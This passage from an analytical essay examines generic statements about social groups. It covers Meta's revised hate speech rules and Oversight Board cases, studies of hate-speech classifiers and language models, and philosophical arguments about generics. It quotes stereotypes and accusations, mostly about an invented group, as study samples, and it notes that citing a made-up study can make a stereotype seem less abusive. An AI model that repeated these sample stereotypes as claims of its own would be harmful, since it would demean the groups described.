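| "Velmians rob banks" | Removed unless the context limits it | Allowed |
| "Velmians are bank robbers" | Removed | Removed as an insult |
| "Immigrants are thieves" | Removed | Allowed |
| "Velmians are born less intelligent than other people" | Removed | Removed unless the user offers support |

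In these examples, the new policy is almost the reverse of an expressed-attitude test. Users may say they hate Velmians but may not call them liars. Attitude still matters in some cases, since the policy continues to prohibit most cursing at protected groups and saying that they make you vomit.

The row about immigrants shows that moving an allegation to another tier can change who is protected against it. Meta protects immigrants, as such, only against Tier 1 attacks. The old Tier 1 included calling people thieves or other ordinary criminals, but the new one includes only allegations of serious crimes, and allegations of basic criminality are now in Tier 2. Immigrants therefore lost their protection against these lesser allegations, although the sentence about protecting them hardly changed.

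The move also had an odd effect on quantified statements, because the exemption for claims about less than half of a group appears only in Tier 1. Read literally, the policy exempts "some Velmians are murderers" but not the milder accusation "some Velmians are thieves". Reviewers probably don't apply it that way, but nothing in the public text rules out that reading.

The leaked examples are also hard to reconcile. The material allows a post saying all immigrants are thieves and another saying every Japanese person belongs to the yakuza, a criminal organization, but prohibits one calling all Black people drug dealers. The difference between the tiers could explain why immigrants get less protection, but not why the yakuza post is allowed, because national origin has the same protection as race. Meta later told The Intercept that another example, about a transgender teenager, was a mistake,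 so the material may contain other errors.

Of these rules, only the one on intelligence mentions evidence, and the standard seems to be low. One permitted example is a user who says they read a statistical study showing that one religious group is smarter than another. The Intercept could not tell whether the user would have to link to the study or merely say that it exists. The material also allows users to claim, without any support, that one race is more violent than another.

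### Reasons for the change, and objections

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, gave two reasons for the rewrite. He said the company's systems had become too complicated to enforce, and that its rules on immigration and gender prevented users from saying things that politicians could say in Congress. The Swedish case supports the first reason. Trained reviewers applied the distinction seven times and were wrong each time by Meta's own standard, which is a good argument for dropping it.

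FIRE, an American free-speech organization, welcomed the shift and has argued for narrow, well-defined rules that a platform can enforce consistently. Meta moved toward such rules by dropping the qualified and unqualified categories, but not by allowing one accusation against a group and removing another that looks just like it.

Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, told The Intercept that the new rules were no more neutral than the old ones and that Meta was pandering to one political party. The exceptions give some support to this. Meta prohibits allegations of mental illness against protected groups but allows them when they are based on gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate. Meta would not have needed that exception if it had only wanted simpler rules. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took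 a similar view of Meta's motives, although she had long criticized the company for removing too much. The EFF acknowledged that the old rules had suppressed valuable political speech while protecting people from some kinds of hateful speech.

Other critics were more concerned with the consequences. OpenGlobalRights' *Zuckerberg's "updated" recipe for Meta* predicted more violence both online and offline. The prediction covers the whole package of changes, which also reduced automated enforcement, so it would be very hard to isolate the contribution of generalizations. The Oversight Board asked Meta to examine how the changes might affect the rights of immigrants in particular. Meta replied in its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* that it was assessing whether this was feasible.

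### From "unclear" to "some"

Meta dropped the category of unqualified behavioral statements, but arguments about quantity continue. The policy still prohibits allegations of serious crime against a protected group and exempts statements about less than half of a group, so someone has to decide whether an unquantified sentence is about the group or less than half of it.

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a fake video, apparently made with AI, of a Scottish councillor. In it she says, "Refugees are welcome here, even if they rape our women", and adds that white people do that too. According to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the company left the video up because its experts took the sentence as a claim about what some refugees do, not one equating "all or most refugees" with criminals. In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration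 Views* (2026), the majority read the same words as an allegation against refugees as an entire group and ordered Meta to remove the video. A minority thought that the video attacked the politician's supposed opinions and that political speech deserved more protection.

The grammar doesn't settle the question. "They" refers back to "refugees", which has no quantifier, and the first half of the sentence welcomes refugees in general. But a sentence of this form can also be about a small minority, as with mosquitoes and malaria.

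The sentence also closely resembles the one in the Swedish post. Each is a claim that a group rapes women, with no indication of how many members do. The Board's majority took the Swedish sentence to be about the men who commit violence and the other to be about all refugees. The difference in context may justify this. The Swedish post offered victims a helpline, while the other post attributed an absurd concession to a politician so that viewers would despise her and fear refugees. But then the verdict depends on the posts' purpose, which Meta generally doesn't let its reviewers judge.

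Meta seems to have reversed its default for statements that don't make clear how much of a group they cover. Before 2025, its reviewers removed behavioral statements when they couldn't tell. In the refugee case, its experts read an equally unclear sentence as being about "some". The Oversight Board had already objected to this kind of reading in a decision on posts about migration in the European Union. Its majority recommended that Meta require users to make clear that they mean less than half of a group, for instance by writing "some". A minority replied that the German post neither stated nor implied that most immigrants were gang rapists. Meta's public policy still doesn't require a word like "some".

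Automated systems don't necessarily apply the rules as Meta's experts do. The Oversight Board's *Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine Case* (2026) describes a post in Russian that mocked hostility toward African migrants and blamed bad government for the fact that Ukrainians were "scattering all over the world like cockroaches". Meta's systems removed it for comparing people with insects and rejected the user's appeal, without any human review. When the Board took up the case, Meta's experts called the removal an error because the sentence was about the behavior of "some Ukrainians", not Ukrainians' inherent qualities. The experts still relied on the old distinction between qualities and behavior, while the automated systems apparently reacted to the comparison with cockroaches.

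The Board picked these cases because they were difficult, so they aren't evidence of how often Meta gets ordinary posts wrong. But they show that Meta's experts and the Board can spend months on a single sentence and still disagree about how many people it describes.

### What counting words can settle

The word "all" is the easiest of the wordings for a reviewer or a program to find, and it was the deciding factor in two of the nationality cases. But people also use it to exaggerate. In a comment on the Swedish cases, the Digital Rights Foundation argued that even people who write "all men" often want to draw attention to inequality and don't literally mean that every man is violent. Users can also easily drop "all" to avoid a penalty, and they may lose little of the message, since readers may apply a generic to much of the group anyway.

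"Most" is harder to use as a signal. "Most violent offenders are men" is about offenders, so under Meta's old definition it was not an unqualified statement about men. A reviewer with only a few seconds to decide, or a program that looks for "most" near the name of a group, could easily miss this.

A bare plural has no word like "all" or "some", so a rule about quantity needs a default for these sentences. Removing them when they are unclear also removes posts by people reporting violence, while reading them as "some" allows accusations that many readers will apply to the whole group. Asking users to write "some" would make their posts easier to classify, but a woman describing abuse would then have to word her post more carefully than most people do when they are upset.

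Stating a figure helps less than it seems to, because Meta's current policy, read literally, exempts claims about less than half of a group whether or not they are true. If a user invents a statistic and writes that 40% of Velmians are murderers, the exemption covers the claim, even though anyone who believed it would have good reason to fear every Velmian on the street.

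## What hate classifiers catch and miss

A classifier scores a post in a fraction of a second, faster than Meta's experts or the Oversight Board can review it. Whether classifiers miss harmful generics depends on how often people post generics, which ones do harm, and which ones the classifiers flag. Researchers have counted generics and tested classifiers, but they have mostly measured how abusive readers find a sentence rather than the harm it does.

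### How common group generics are

Peters and Ojea Quintana, in *Are Generics and Negativity about Social Groups Common on Social Media?*, trained a classifier to recognize generics about people and ran it on 1,071,265 English tweets from 2022 about political, ethnic and gender groups. The classifier found generics in 22.4% of the tweets, with shares of 29.8% for ethnic groups, 21.2% for political groups and 18.2% for gender groups. The researchers had predicted that most tweets would contain generics, because philosophers and psychologists often call generics ubiquitous.

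In testing, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 score of 0.72. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged items that really belong to the category, with recall (R), the share of the category that the program finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Accuracy is less informative here, because most tweets contain no generics. An F1 of 0.72 could mean, for example, that 28% of the tweets the classifier called generic were not, and that it missed 28% of the real generics. The overall count could still be about right if the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

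The researchers also counted more sentences as generic than a linguist would. They included sentences with "usually" or "often", sentences about what a group should do, and fragments that made their point with an emoji or a picture. A stricter definition would give a figure below 22.4%. Their search terms didn't cover immigrants, religions or disabilities, and almost two thirds of the tweets were about political groups, which most hate speech policies don't protect. Of the tweets about other groups, 24.5% contain generics.

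A separate program rated the sentiment of each tweet as negative, neutral or positive. The last column of the table combines the neutral and positive tweets.

| Group | Tweets with generics | Negative | Not negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 144,789 | 80.5% | 19.5% |
| Ethnic | 63,042 | 72.7% | 27.3% |
| Gender | 31,846 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| All | 239,677 | 74.4% | 25.6% |

So about a quarter of the tweets with generics were not negative, and among tweets with generics about gender groups, about half were not. These may not be the shares that a rule against hostility would miss, because sentiment is only a rough stand-in for hostility. The program rated the tone of the whole tweet, which may have little to do with the writer's attitude to the group. It would probably rate "Black Americans face discrimination in housing" as negative because discrimination is bad, and it could rate as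 neutral a dry remark that Velmians are less intelligent than other people.

A generic that isn't negative may be harmless. One tweet in the sample says that Black people are the best at everything, and few people would want a platform to remove it. But the table shows that generics without a negative tone are common, especially about gender, so a rule that depends on tone will let many through, harmful or not.

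Tweets with generics also got slightly more likes and retweets than other tweets. The differences were statistically significant, but even tiny differences usually are in a sample of a million, and the effect sizes were only 0.011 and 0.023 on a scale with a maximum of 1. This is very weak evidence that generic wording helps a claim spread.

### Rewording a stereotype

Lommel, Eder and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negative Stereotypes*, measured how the wording of a stereotype affects how abusive it seems. They collected stereotypes about Black people, gay people, Jews, Muslims and women from websites and from members of these groups. They dropped every sentence with obviously negative wording and simplified the rest into generics such as "women make good cooks". They also added ordinary facts, such as that Muslims pray toward Mecca. This gave them 1,274 generics, which they reworded in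 eight ways while keeping the group and the trait the same. Five native English speakers from the group described then labeled each sentence as abusive, not abusive or unknown, and the researchers used the majority label.

The table shows the share of sentences with each wording that the majority labeled abusive. The examples are invented.

| Wording | Stereotypes | Ordinary facts |
|---|---|---|
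| "All Velmians play the nose harp" | 76.1% | 43.9% |
| "If you are Velmian, you play the nose harp" | 74.1% | 33.8% |
| "Velmians always play the nose harp" | 73.7% | 46.1% |
| "Velmians play the nose harp" | 60.6% | 19.6% |
| "We Velmians play the nose harp" | 52.9% | 12.5% |
| "Many Velmians play the nose harp" | 27.1% | 6.1% |
| "A journal survey reported that Velmians play the nose harp" | 22.4% | 4.1% |
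| "Orla is Velmian and she plays the nose harp" | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| "Some Velmians play the nose harp" | 7.2% | 3.0% |

The plain generic is much closer to "all" than to "many". This fits the experiments in which people who heard a generic about an invented group concluded that nearly every member had the trait. Using "many" cut the share of abusive stereotypes by more than half, which suggests that a small change of wording can make a large difference to the people described.

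The result for the journal survey is more troubling. The share fell from 60.6% to 22.4%, even though the sentence still contains the generic and the researchers made up the survey. They think raters assumed that someone who reports a finding may not hold the view. A user could exploit this by inventing a study to spread a stereotype. Similarly, under Meta's leaked training material, users may cite a study when they compare the intelligence of two groups.

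Adding "some" almost removed the impression of abuse, but not always. Raters objected to the statement that some women are compliant, apparently because it implies that most women are difficult. A program that treats "some" as a sign of safety would miss this, and checking the generic version would not reveal the problem, because that version expresses a different stereotype.

The figures for ordinary facts are harder to interpret. Raters found 43.9% of them abusive when worded with "all", perhaps because "all" turns a true generalization into a false one. But they also found 19.6% of the plain generics abusive. For plain generics about gay people, the figure was 27.3%. The researchers had found so few suitable facts about this group that they wrote some trivial ones themselves, such as that gay people cook dinner in their kitchen. Some raters may have wondered why anyone would say this about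 gay people in particular.

The researchers then replaced the group in each plain generic with each of the other four and had raters from the new group label the result. The label changed for 44.4% of the sentences, with 32.9% going from abusive to acceptable and 11.5% from acceptable to abusive. Only 20.9% of the traits kept the same label for all five groups. Raters labeled working in finance abusive as a claim about Jews but not about women, for whom it contradicts the usual stereotype. They labeled a few traits, such as all having the same jobs, abusive for every group.

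Muslim raters found 31.3% of the generic stereotypes about Muslims abusive, while gay raters found 85.0% of those about gay people abusive. The stereotypes about Muslims may have been milder, or the Muslim raters may have been harder to offend. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations because different people rated each group's stereotypes. Either way, a list of forbidden traits that applied equally to every group would prohibit many sentences that the people they describe don't mind.

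These findings concern only traits that are not negative. Lommel and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing the group usually made no difference when the trait was negative, so an accusation of crime is probably abusive whichever group it is about. Their experiment does not show whether changing "Velmians steal" to "many Velmians steal" would soften it as much as the same change softens a remark about cooking. The ratings also measure offense, which may be a poor guide to harm. For example, "A journal survey reported that Velmians are bad at algebra" might offend fewer people than "Velmians are bad at algebra" but convince more teachers.

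### Can classifiers predict the ratings?

Lommel and colleagues next tested how well classifiers could predict the labels. They measured this with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and acceptable sentences. Slightly under half of the plain generics were abusive, so random guessing would score about 0.50.

| Classifier | Plain generics | "Some" |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, identity attack | 0.56 | 0.55 |
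| Classifier trained on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4, asked whether the sentence is offensive | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4, told to answer "yes" at the slightest suspicion | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on these sentences and GPT-4's answers | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| One human rater | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Perspective did little better than guessing. GPT-4 improved when the prompt told it to be more suspicious, which suggests that with the plain question it had missed many sentences that group members found abusive. The human score is somewhat inflated because the rater's own vote counted toward the majority.

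These results support the claim that classifiers miss calmly worded stereotypes, at least when the group itself judges what is abusive. They don't show that the classifiers failed at their own task, since the researchers had removed the kind of negative sentence that Perspective is meant to detect. Many people also wouldn't want a platform to block "women make good cooks", even if most of the women who rated it found it abusive.

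The researchers also tried a rule that ignored content and gave every sentence with the same wording the same label. It averaged only 0.42. Another rule ignored the changes in wording and gave each reworded sentence the correct label for the plain generic. It scored 0.73. So a program must use what the sentence claims and about whom, but it will still make many mistakes if it ignores how much of the group the sentence covers.

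### Stereotypes in hate speech datasets

A classifier learns from its examples, so it matters whether the standard datasets count a stereotype without slurs as hate. Three of the best-known datasets do, in different ways. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) describes all three.

Latent Hatred, also called the Implicit Hate Corpus, contains tweets from the accounts of American extremist groups. Annotators sorted the tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and neither, with stereotyping as one type of implicit hate. Social Bias Frames contains posts from Reddit and Twitter. Its annotators marked whether each post was offensive and wrote down what it implied about a group, so a label can spell out a stereotype that the post only hints at. ToxiGen contains toxic and harmless statements about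 13 minorities, all written by a language model.

*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) reports that the Latent Hatred dataset has 21,480 tweets. About a third are implicitly hateful, and 1,133 of those are labeled as stereotyping. When Brook and Markov asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash whether each tweet in their test set was hate speech, it scored a macro-F1 of 0.70. A small classifier trained on the other tweets scored 0.72, or 0.75 when it also received background information that Gemini had written about each tweet.

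They also report results by type. For stereotyping, Gemini had an F1 of 0.39 and the small classifier 0.57. These scores don't measure how many stereotypes the programs would label harmless, because in this test the programs only had to sort tweets into types of implicit hate. A program that labels a stereotype as irony loses points here, even though it might still have recognized the tweet as hateful.

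Some of the labels are doubtful too. Brook and Markov found a tweet that reported that more Israeli Jews were moving to Berlin and linked to what was probably a news article. The dataset labels it as hateful stereotyping. A classifier that didn't flag this tweet would lose points for a decision most moderators would consider correct.

Larger models do better on the basic question of whether a tweet is hateful. Cheremetiev and colleagues adapted several embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, and trained them on the implicit and non-hateful tweets in Latent Hatred. The model with the best macro-F1, 0.82, caught 74% of the implicit hate and wrongly flagged 10% of the non-hateful tweets. Another model caught 80% but wrongly flagged 14%. Both did much better than guessing, but each missed at least a fifth of the implicit hate.

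Scores often fall when a classifier meets a new dataset. In *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, Muhamad and Sari (2026) trained two older, smaller models on Latent Hatred with several methods. Macro-F1 was 76–78% on Latent Hatred but only 52–65% on Social Bias Frames and DynaHate, a set of examples that people wrote to fool a classifier. The models may have learned the topics and habits of extremist accounts more than what makes a statement hateful. But what counts as hate also differs between datasets, since researchers usually treat any post in Social Bias Frames as hate if its average offensiveness score is at least 0.5. Larger models do better here too. The largest model that Cheremetiev and colleagues trained on Latent Hatred scored 0.77 on Social Bias Frames and 0.85 on ToxiGen.

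Much of this research treats implicit hate as a problem of working out what a comment means. In *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that sends comments with an obvious meaning to a small, fast model, and comments that depend on a hidden target or missing context to a large language model. They report that GPT-4 and Llama 3 do worse on their own than with extra steps such as a written explanation or a structured debate. "Velmians steal" would presumably go to the small model, because its meaning is obvious. The difficulty is deciding whether the policy should cover it, and a better reading of the sentence won't settle that.

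These results are limited evidence about the most capable classifiers and the calmest generics. The language models in these studies, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind those of late 2026, which may do much better. Latent Hatred draws on extremist accounts, whose posts rarely sound like the fond headmaster or the sympathetic volunteer at the food bank. ToxiGen's statements are probably closer to theirs, but a language model wrote them on request.

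### Changing the definition

Melis and colleagues tested how much the definition of hate speech affects a language model's output. They put definitions built from their taxonomy into the prompts of three small models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Flan-T5-XL) and tested each model on 3,901 examples from each of three datasets.

The most useful comparison for generics comes from adding one sentence to the definition of hate speech given to the model. The sentence states that hate speech can be implicit and may use irony, stereotypes or misinformation. The table gives macro-F1 in percent without and with this sentence, with the rest of the definition unchanged. HateCheck is a set of short sentences that researchers wrote to expose particular weaknesses in classifiers. Learning from the Worst is another name for DynaHate.

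| Model | HateCheck, without | HateCheck, with | Learning from the Worst, without | Learning from the Worst, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79.7 | 77.4 | 74.2 | 73.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.9 | 80.7 | 56.1 | 61.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 75.7 | 75.7 | 63.0 | 63.3 |

The sentence about indirect hate improved Mistral's results, worsened Llama's and barely changed Flan-T5's. Llama already tended to flag too much, and any definition made it miss less hate but flag more acceptable text. Mistral tended to miss hate, so stating that hate can be indirect was more likely to help.

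Llama got its best HateCheck score, 84.8, when it was given no definition. Melis and colleagues suspect that HateCheck was in Llama's training data. If so, the score may partly reflect memorized answers.

Adding exceptions also made some errors more common. When the definition stated that some offensive content is not hate speech, Mistral's error rate on acceptable sentences that merely look hateful fell from 34.8% to 23.3%, but its error rate on hateful sentences with disguised spelling rose from 20.8% to 29.2%. These were small models, and larger ones may follow a definition more closely, but a policy team that adds a clause on stereotypes, or an exception for people who report discrimination, still has to test it on the model it will use.

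### Flagging acceptable speech

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. It used four datasets, including ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames, and also changed individual words to see how the scores responded. Overall performance was 0.59 for Google's Natural Language API, 0.62 for Perspective, 0.74 for Amazon, 0.81 for Microsoft and 0.83 for OpenAI.

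All five services missed too much implicit hate, especially against LGBTQ people. They also flagged too much acceptable speech, including replies that argue against hate, reclaimed slurs, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate, which may explain both errors. A service that does this is more likely to flag a sentence about discrimination against Black Americans and may miss a demeaning one that never names the group.

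The services have probably changed since then. The only model dates the providers disclosed were from 2023, and Perspective is about to close. But newer classifiers have been similarly sensitive to group names. Cheremetiev and colleagues gave their largest classifier the same short generic, an insult about intelligence, with different groups as the subject. Its probability of hate was 0.69 for Jews, 0.68 for Muslims, 0.65 for Black people, 0.55 for gay people and 0.53 for white people, and 0.41 when the subject was just "they". With a threshold of 0.6, a platform would remove the insult for the first three groups and allow it for the other two. This is only one sentence, but the researchers also found that the classifier tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people.

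Classifiers can wrongly flag people who quote a stereotype to argue against it. HateCheck includes sentences that mention a hateful statement in order to condemn it, and Melis and colleagues report that Llama-3 got 93.75% of them wrong. More context doesn't reliably help. In Brook and Markov's study, one tweet warned that joining a far-right movement ruins people's lives. The small classifier passed the tweet on its own but flagged it when given a paragraph of background on the movement's ideology. Across the test tweets, the extra background caused new false alarms for 4.4% and new misses for 3.6%, although the overall score improved.

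Even a modest false positive rate matters when violations are rare. The classifier that caught 80% of the implicit hate in Latent Hatred also wrongly flagged 14% of the other tweets. At those rates, if 1% of a platform's posts were implicitly hateful, it would correctly flag about 800 of every 100,000 posts and wrongly flag about 14,000, so only about 5% of flagged posts would be violations. In practice the false positive rate should be lower, because ordinary posts look less like hate than extremists' non-hateful tweets do. But a platform that made its classifier more likely to flag generics could still easily remove far more acceptable sentences than harmful ones.

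### A paired test for generics

None of these results isolates the effect of generic wording on how a classifier labels a damaging claim. Lommel and colleagues came closest by changing the wording while keeping the group and trait the same. But they left out negative traits, which are the main concern of most hate speech policies. They also scored each wording separately and did not report how often a classifier labeled two versions of the same claim differently.

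A paired test could fill this gap by varying wording and tone independently. For each group and trait, researchers would write four versions:

| | Calm | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | "Velmians steal" | "I can't stand Velmians. Velmians steal" |
| Quantified | "Some Velmians steal" | "I can't stand Velmians. Some Velmians steal" |

Suppose researchers do this for 200 damaging traits, and a classifier flags 30% of the calm generics, 20% of the calm quantified statements and 90% of the hostile generics. Hostility would then raise the flag rate for generics by 60 percentage points, while generic wording would raise the rate for calm statements by only 10. That would be good evidence that the classifier responds mainly to expressed attitude. If it instead flagged 85% of the calm generics, the claim that it misses them would be wrong, at least for these traits.

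The pairs also help to show whether a small difference is real. Suppose that in 26 pairs the classifier flags only the calm generic, and in 6 only the version with "some". The other pairs get the same verdict twice, so they say nothing about the effect of the wording. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, compares the two kinds of disagreement:

(26 − 6)² / (26 + 6) = 12.5

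Any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Adding "some" also makes the sentence longer, which could itself change the score. A control such as "Indeed, Velmians steal" would add a word without limiting the claim. The researchers should repeat the test with real groups, because a classifier that relies on group names may not flag any sentence about Velmians. They should also include acceptable generics, such as "Velmians face discrimination in housing", to check whether a classifier that catches more damaging sentences also blocks more acceptable ones.

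The test would still measure only what the classifier flags. To find out which of the missed sentences do harm, the researchers would have to show them to readers and measure the effect. Each reader could see the generic, the version with "some" or an unrelated sentence, then estimate how many Velmians steal and decide whether to rent a room to one. An invented group is better for this part because the study then can't worsen participants' opinion of a real one.

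## Which generalizations about groups are legitimate

A test that counts how many damaging generics a classifier flags also needs a set of sentences that the classifier should not flag. At least five types of claim about groups belong in that set. Someone hostile can imitate each type, so a sentence's form is rarely enough to show that it is legitimate.

### Five types of claim

Statistical and medical findings are the easiest to defend. "Women develop osteoporosis more often than men" helps doctors decide whom to screen. To check such a claim, a reader needs to know whom the researchers studied, when, and what the comparison group was. A hostile speaker can invent a study or quote a real figure that measures something else, such as the share of violent offenders who are men when the subject is the share of men who are violent. Lommel and colleagues' raters found stereotypes much less abusive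 when they were attributed to an invented study. Asking for a link to the study helps against invented studies but not against misused figures.

Descriptions of a group's laws or religious duties should be checked against the rules themselves, not against how members behave. Stegenga (2024), in *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes*, gives "Canadians elect a prime minister" as a generic that is not a stereotype, because it concerns Canada's laws rather than Canadians' tendencies. The example is slightly wrong as a description of those laws, since Canadians elect members of Parliament, and the leader who has the support of the House of Commons becomes prime minister. "Muslims fast during Ramadan" states a religious duty, so it remains a fair description although children, sick people and some others don't fast. A hostile speaker can present a ruling as what the religion demands, even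 though few clerics accept it, and then talk as if all the religion's followers wanted it. Bloomfield, in *Slippery Generics and the Key Schema*, describes slips of this sort, including one between what is characteristic of a group and what a norm requires.

Prevalence often doesn't matter for reports of discrimination. Researchers can send matched Black and white applicants to ask about the same apartments and compare the answers. If landlords turn the Black applicants away more often, that supports "Black Americans face discrimination in housing", even though it doesn't show what share of Black Americans landlords have refused. But a sentence shouldn't be exempt from the question of prevalence just because its subject is a victim, because it may also accuse another group, as "Our people get robbed by Velmians" accuses Velmians of robbery.

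People also need to be able to criticize a powerful group's conduct, as in "men in this company promote other men". Promotion records would support the claim, and naming the company limits it. Context can also limit a broader claim, as the helpline and the woman's story did in the Swedish post about men's violence. The most dangerous imitation of such criticism describes a vulnerable minority as secretly powerful. People who spread antisemitic conspiracy theories do this, which lets them present hatred of Jews as resistance to an elite. Moderators therefore can't rely on a post's own account of who has power.

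Finally, members of a group make statements about their own group, such as "we autistic people find eye contact tiring". The writer's experience is good evidence that this happens, and the writer can explain what it is like, but one person can't speak for everyone with the diagnosis. Raters from the groups concerned still found about half of the stereotypes abusive when the sentence began with "we". Anyone can type "we", and a moderator usually can't check whether the writer belongs to the group.

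### Generics in science

Scientists often make generic statements without giving a figure. The philosopher Olivier Lemeire, in *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, cites a study in which 89% of the psychology articles examined had at least one generic in the title, highlights or abstract. He thinks there are good reasons for this. On his theory, "Ks are F" means that F is one of the properties that make K a useful category for the discipline, so the sentence's implications depend on what the discipline uses its categories for. The physics finding "Sound waves carry gravitational mass" applies to every sound wave, while the psychology title "Americans overestimate social class mobility" reports an average. A generic also lets researchers agree that something happens before they know exactly under what conditions.

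Outsiders may misread these sentences. Suppose the real rate of mobility is 30%, four people guess 28% and a fifth guesses 60%. Their average guess is 34.4%, so as a group they overestimate mobility, although four of the five underestimate it. A reader who took "people overestimate mobility" to mean that most of them do would be wrong. Lemeire accepts that novices may make this mistake and suspects that experts sometimes do too. He also thinks generics may encourage psychologists to extend findings about Western volunteers to people in general.

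His account suggests that a generic can be acceptable in a journal but need rewording elsewhere. A researcher who writes "autistic people avoid eye contact" for colleagues can expect them to know that the studies compared group averages. A teacher who reads the same words in a leaflet may expect every autistic pupil to look away.

### Should people avoid generics about social groups?

Some philosophers think that many group generics mislead even when the facts seem to support them. Haslanger (2010), in *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground*, notes that a generic can suggest more than its literal content. "Women have noses" is true but odd because it suggests that having a nose has something to do with being a woman, so a natural reply is "Well, humans have noses." "Women are submissive" likewise suggests something about women's nature.

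If nobody objects, the suggestion enters the common ground, which is what the people in a conversation take for granted. Haslanger therefore recommends denying the sentence, and would deny that women are submissive even if every woman were. The denial rejects the suggestion without disputing the numbers. Similarly, someone who says "He's not meeting a woman, he's meeting his wife!" knows that the wife is a woman, and is rejecting what the word "woman" suggested. In a later paper, Haslanger adds that people often take what is statistically normal for a kind to be due to its nature, and use ideas about nature to support social norms. They can then go from observing that most mothers stay home with their babies to advising that mothers should.

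Leslie is particularly worried about how quickly people generalize from a few frightening incidents. One of her historical cases is the prejudice against Algerians in 1920s France that followed a single incident. She suggests using fewer labels and generics for racial, ethnic and religious groups, for example by saying "person who follows Islam" instead of "Muslim". Wodak and Leslie (2017) discuss a father who uses a generic about Black people to explain to his children why the maid hasn't come to work. In their view, he tells the children that Black people are essentially different from white people and therefore unreliable, and that this is why the maid is absent. They think he most likely could not have conveyed all of that to children any other way.

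Taken literally, Leslie's advice would discourage "Black Americans face discrimination in housing", because the sentence is a generic about a racial group. Haslanger considers two similar sentences, that women are oppressed and that Black people in the United States suffer racism, and offers two defenses of them. The first is that the speaker is obviously criticizing the treatment, so nobody will think she considers it natural. The second is that the suggested connection is real, since being Black is a good predictor of unjust treatment. Haslanger is not convinced by the second.

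"Men are violent" is harder for this view. It suggests that violence comes from being male, which would be a reason to deny the sentence. But a speaker who blames the way boys grow up can say that she, too, is criticizing a social arrangement. Her defense works only if listeners recognize her purpose, and a stranger who reads the sentence in a social media feed may not.

Saul (2017), in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, thinks the attention to generics is a mistake. A shopkeeper who noticed Saul's feminist bag told her that many Asian men are abusive to women, and that a friend of a friend was an example. Neither remark was a generic, but both implied that the men's ethnicity was relevant to the abuse, since there was otherwise no reason to mention it. Saul argues that almost any mention of a group carries this suggestion of relevance. She finds this more plausible than the idea that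 such remarks suggest something about the group's nature, because people can usually make sense of a remark without attributing any such view to the speaker.

She also objected that most of the experiments on essentialism compared generics with statements about one individual, so they could not show that "most" or "many" would be safer. In 2021, Elena Hoicka and colleagues compared generics with sentences that used words such as "most". Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues report in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought* that both kinds of sentence led children and adults to expect the next member of an invented group to have the trait. Neither kind made them more essentialist.

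This supports Saul's claim that generics aren't special, but it conflicts with the experiments in which generics did increase essentialism. Neufeld and colleagues also warn that the results depend on how researchers measure essentialism. The finding at least gives reason to doubt that changing "Velmians steal" to "many Velmians steal" would do much good, even though Lommel and colleagues' raters found stereotypes far less abusive with "many".

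Saul also objects that Leslie's own theory undermines her advice. If people leap from single incidents to whole groups, they will do so whether or not anyone utters a generic. Leslie notes that many European explorers reported particular incidents responsibly and that their readers formed stereotypes anyway. Saul is more concerned about crime reports that mention a suspect's race when he is Black but not when he is white. Each report may be accurate and about one man, so a rule on generics would not cover it.

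Saul also thinks some generics are good for children to hear, such as "girls play football", or a reminder that Muslims are celebrating Eid and that a friend would enjoy a greeting. There is a possible drawback, as there was in answering one generic about Zarpies with another. Rhodes (2025) reports that the effects of generics on children are sometimes the same whatever the content, but Neufeld and colleagues conclude that content is crucial, partly because of Noyes and Keil's results.

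Saul wants people to ask for evidence and relevance whenever a speaker brings up a group, rather than avoid generics. "Black Americans face discrimination in housing" passes easily, because race is the basis of the discrimination. Someone who says "men are violent" would have to explain what being male has to do with violence and how many men they mean. These questions are useful in a conversation but less useful to a moderator, who has to decide without the answers.

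The philosopher Katherine Ritchie makes the strongest case for keeping some racial and gender generics. Many generics are true only if they reflect a systematic pattern rather than an accidental correlation, and Ritchie argues that this makes them the best way to describe structural violence and discrimination. Adding a quantifier to "Black Americans face discrimination in housing" does seem to make it worse. "Some" makes the claim too weak, since some members of nearly every group face such discrimination. "Most" would turn it into a claim about how many people have been discriminated against, when the complaint is that landlords treat similar applicants differently because of race.

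Another advantage of generics, according to Ritchie, is that they persist despite counterexamples. One Black family that found an apartment without trouble doesn't refute the sentence about housing. People often act as if it did, though, and Saul complains that it is too easy to dismiss a true generic by citing a single exception. The same persistence helps people who want to say that immigrants commit crimes. A defender of Ritchie's view therefore needs evidence of the pattern itself, because both true and false generics can survive exceptions.

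"Men are violent" could describe such a pattern, but it leaves out the victims and the cause. "Women face violence from male partners" describes much the same pattern and is probably less likely to sound like a remark about men's nature. That is a reason to prefer the second wording when there is a choice, but it is far from enough reason to remove the first. The sentence about housing has no such alternative, so Ritchie's argument supports it more strongly.

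### When a stereotype matches the figures

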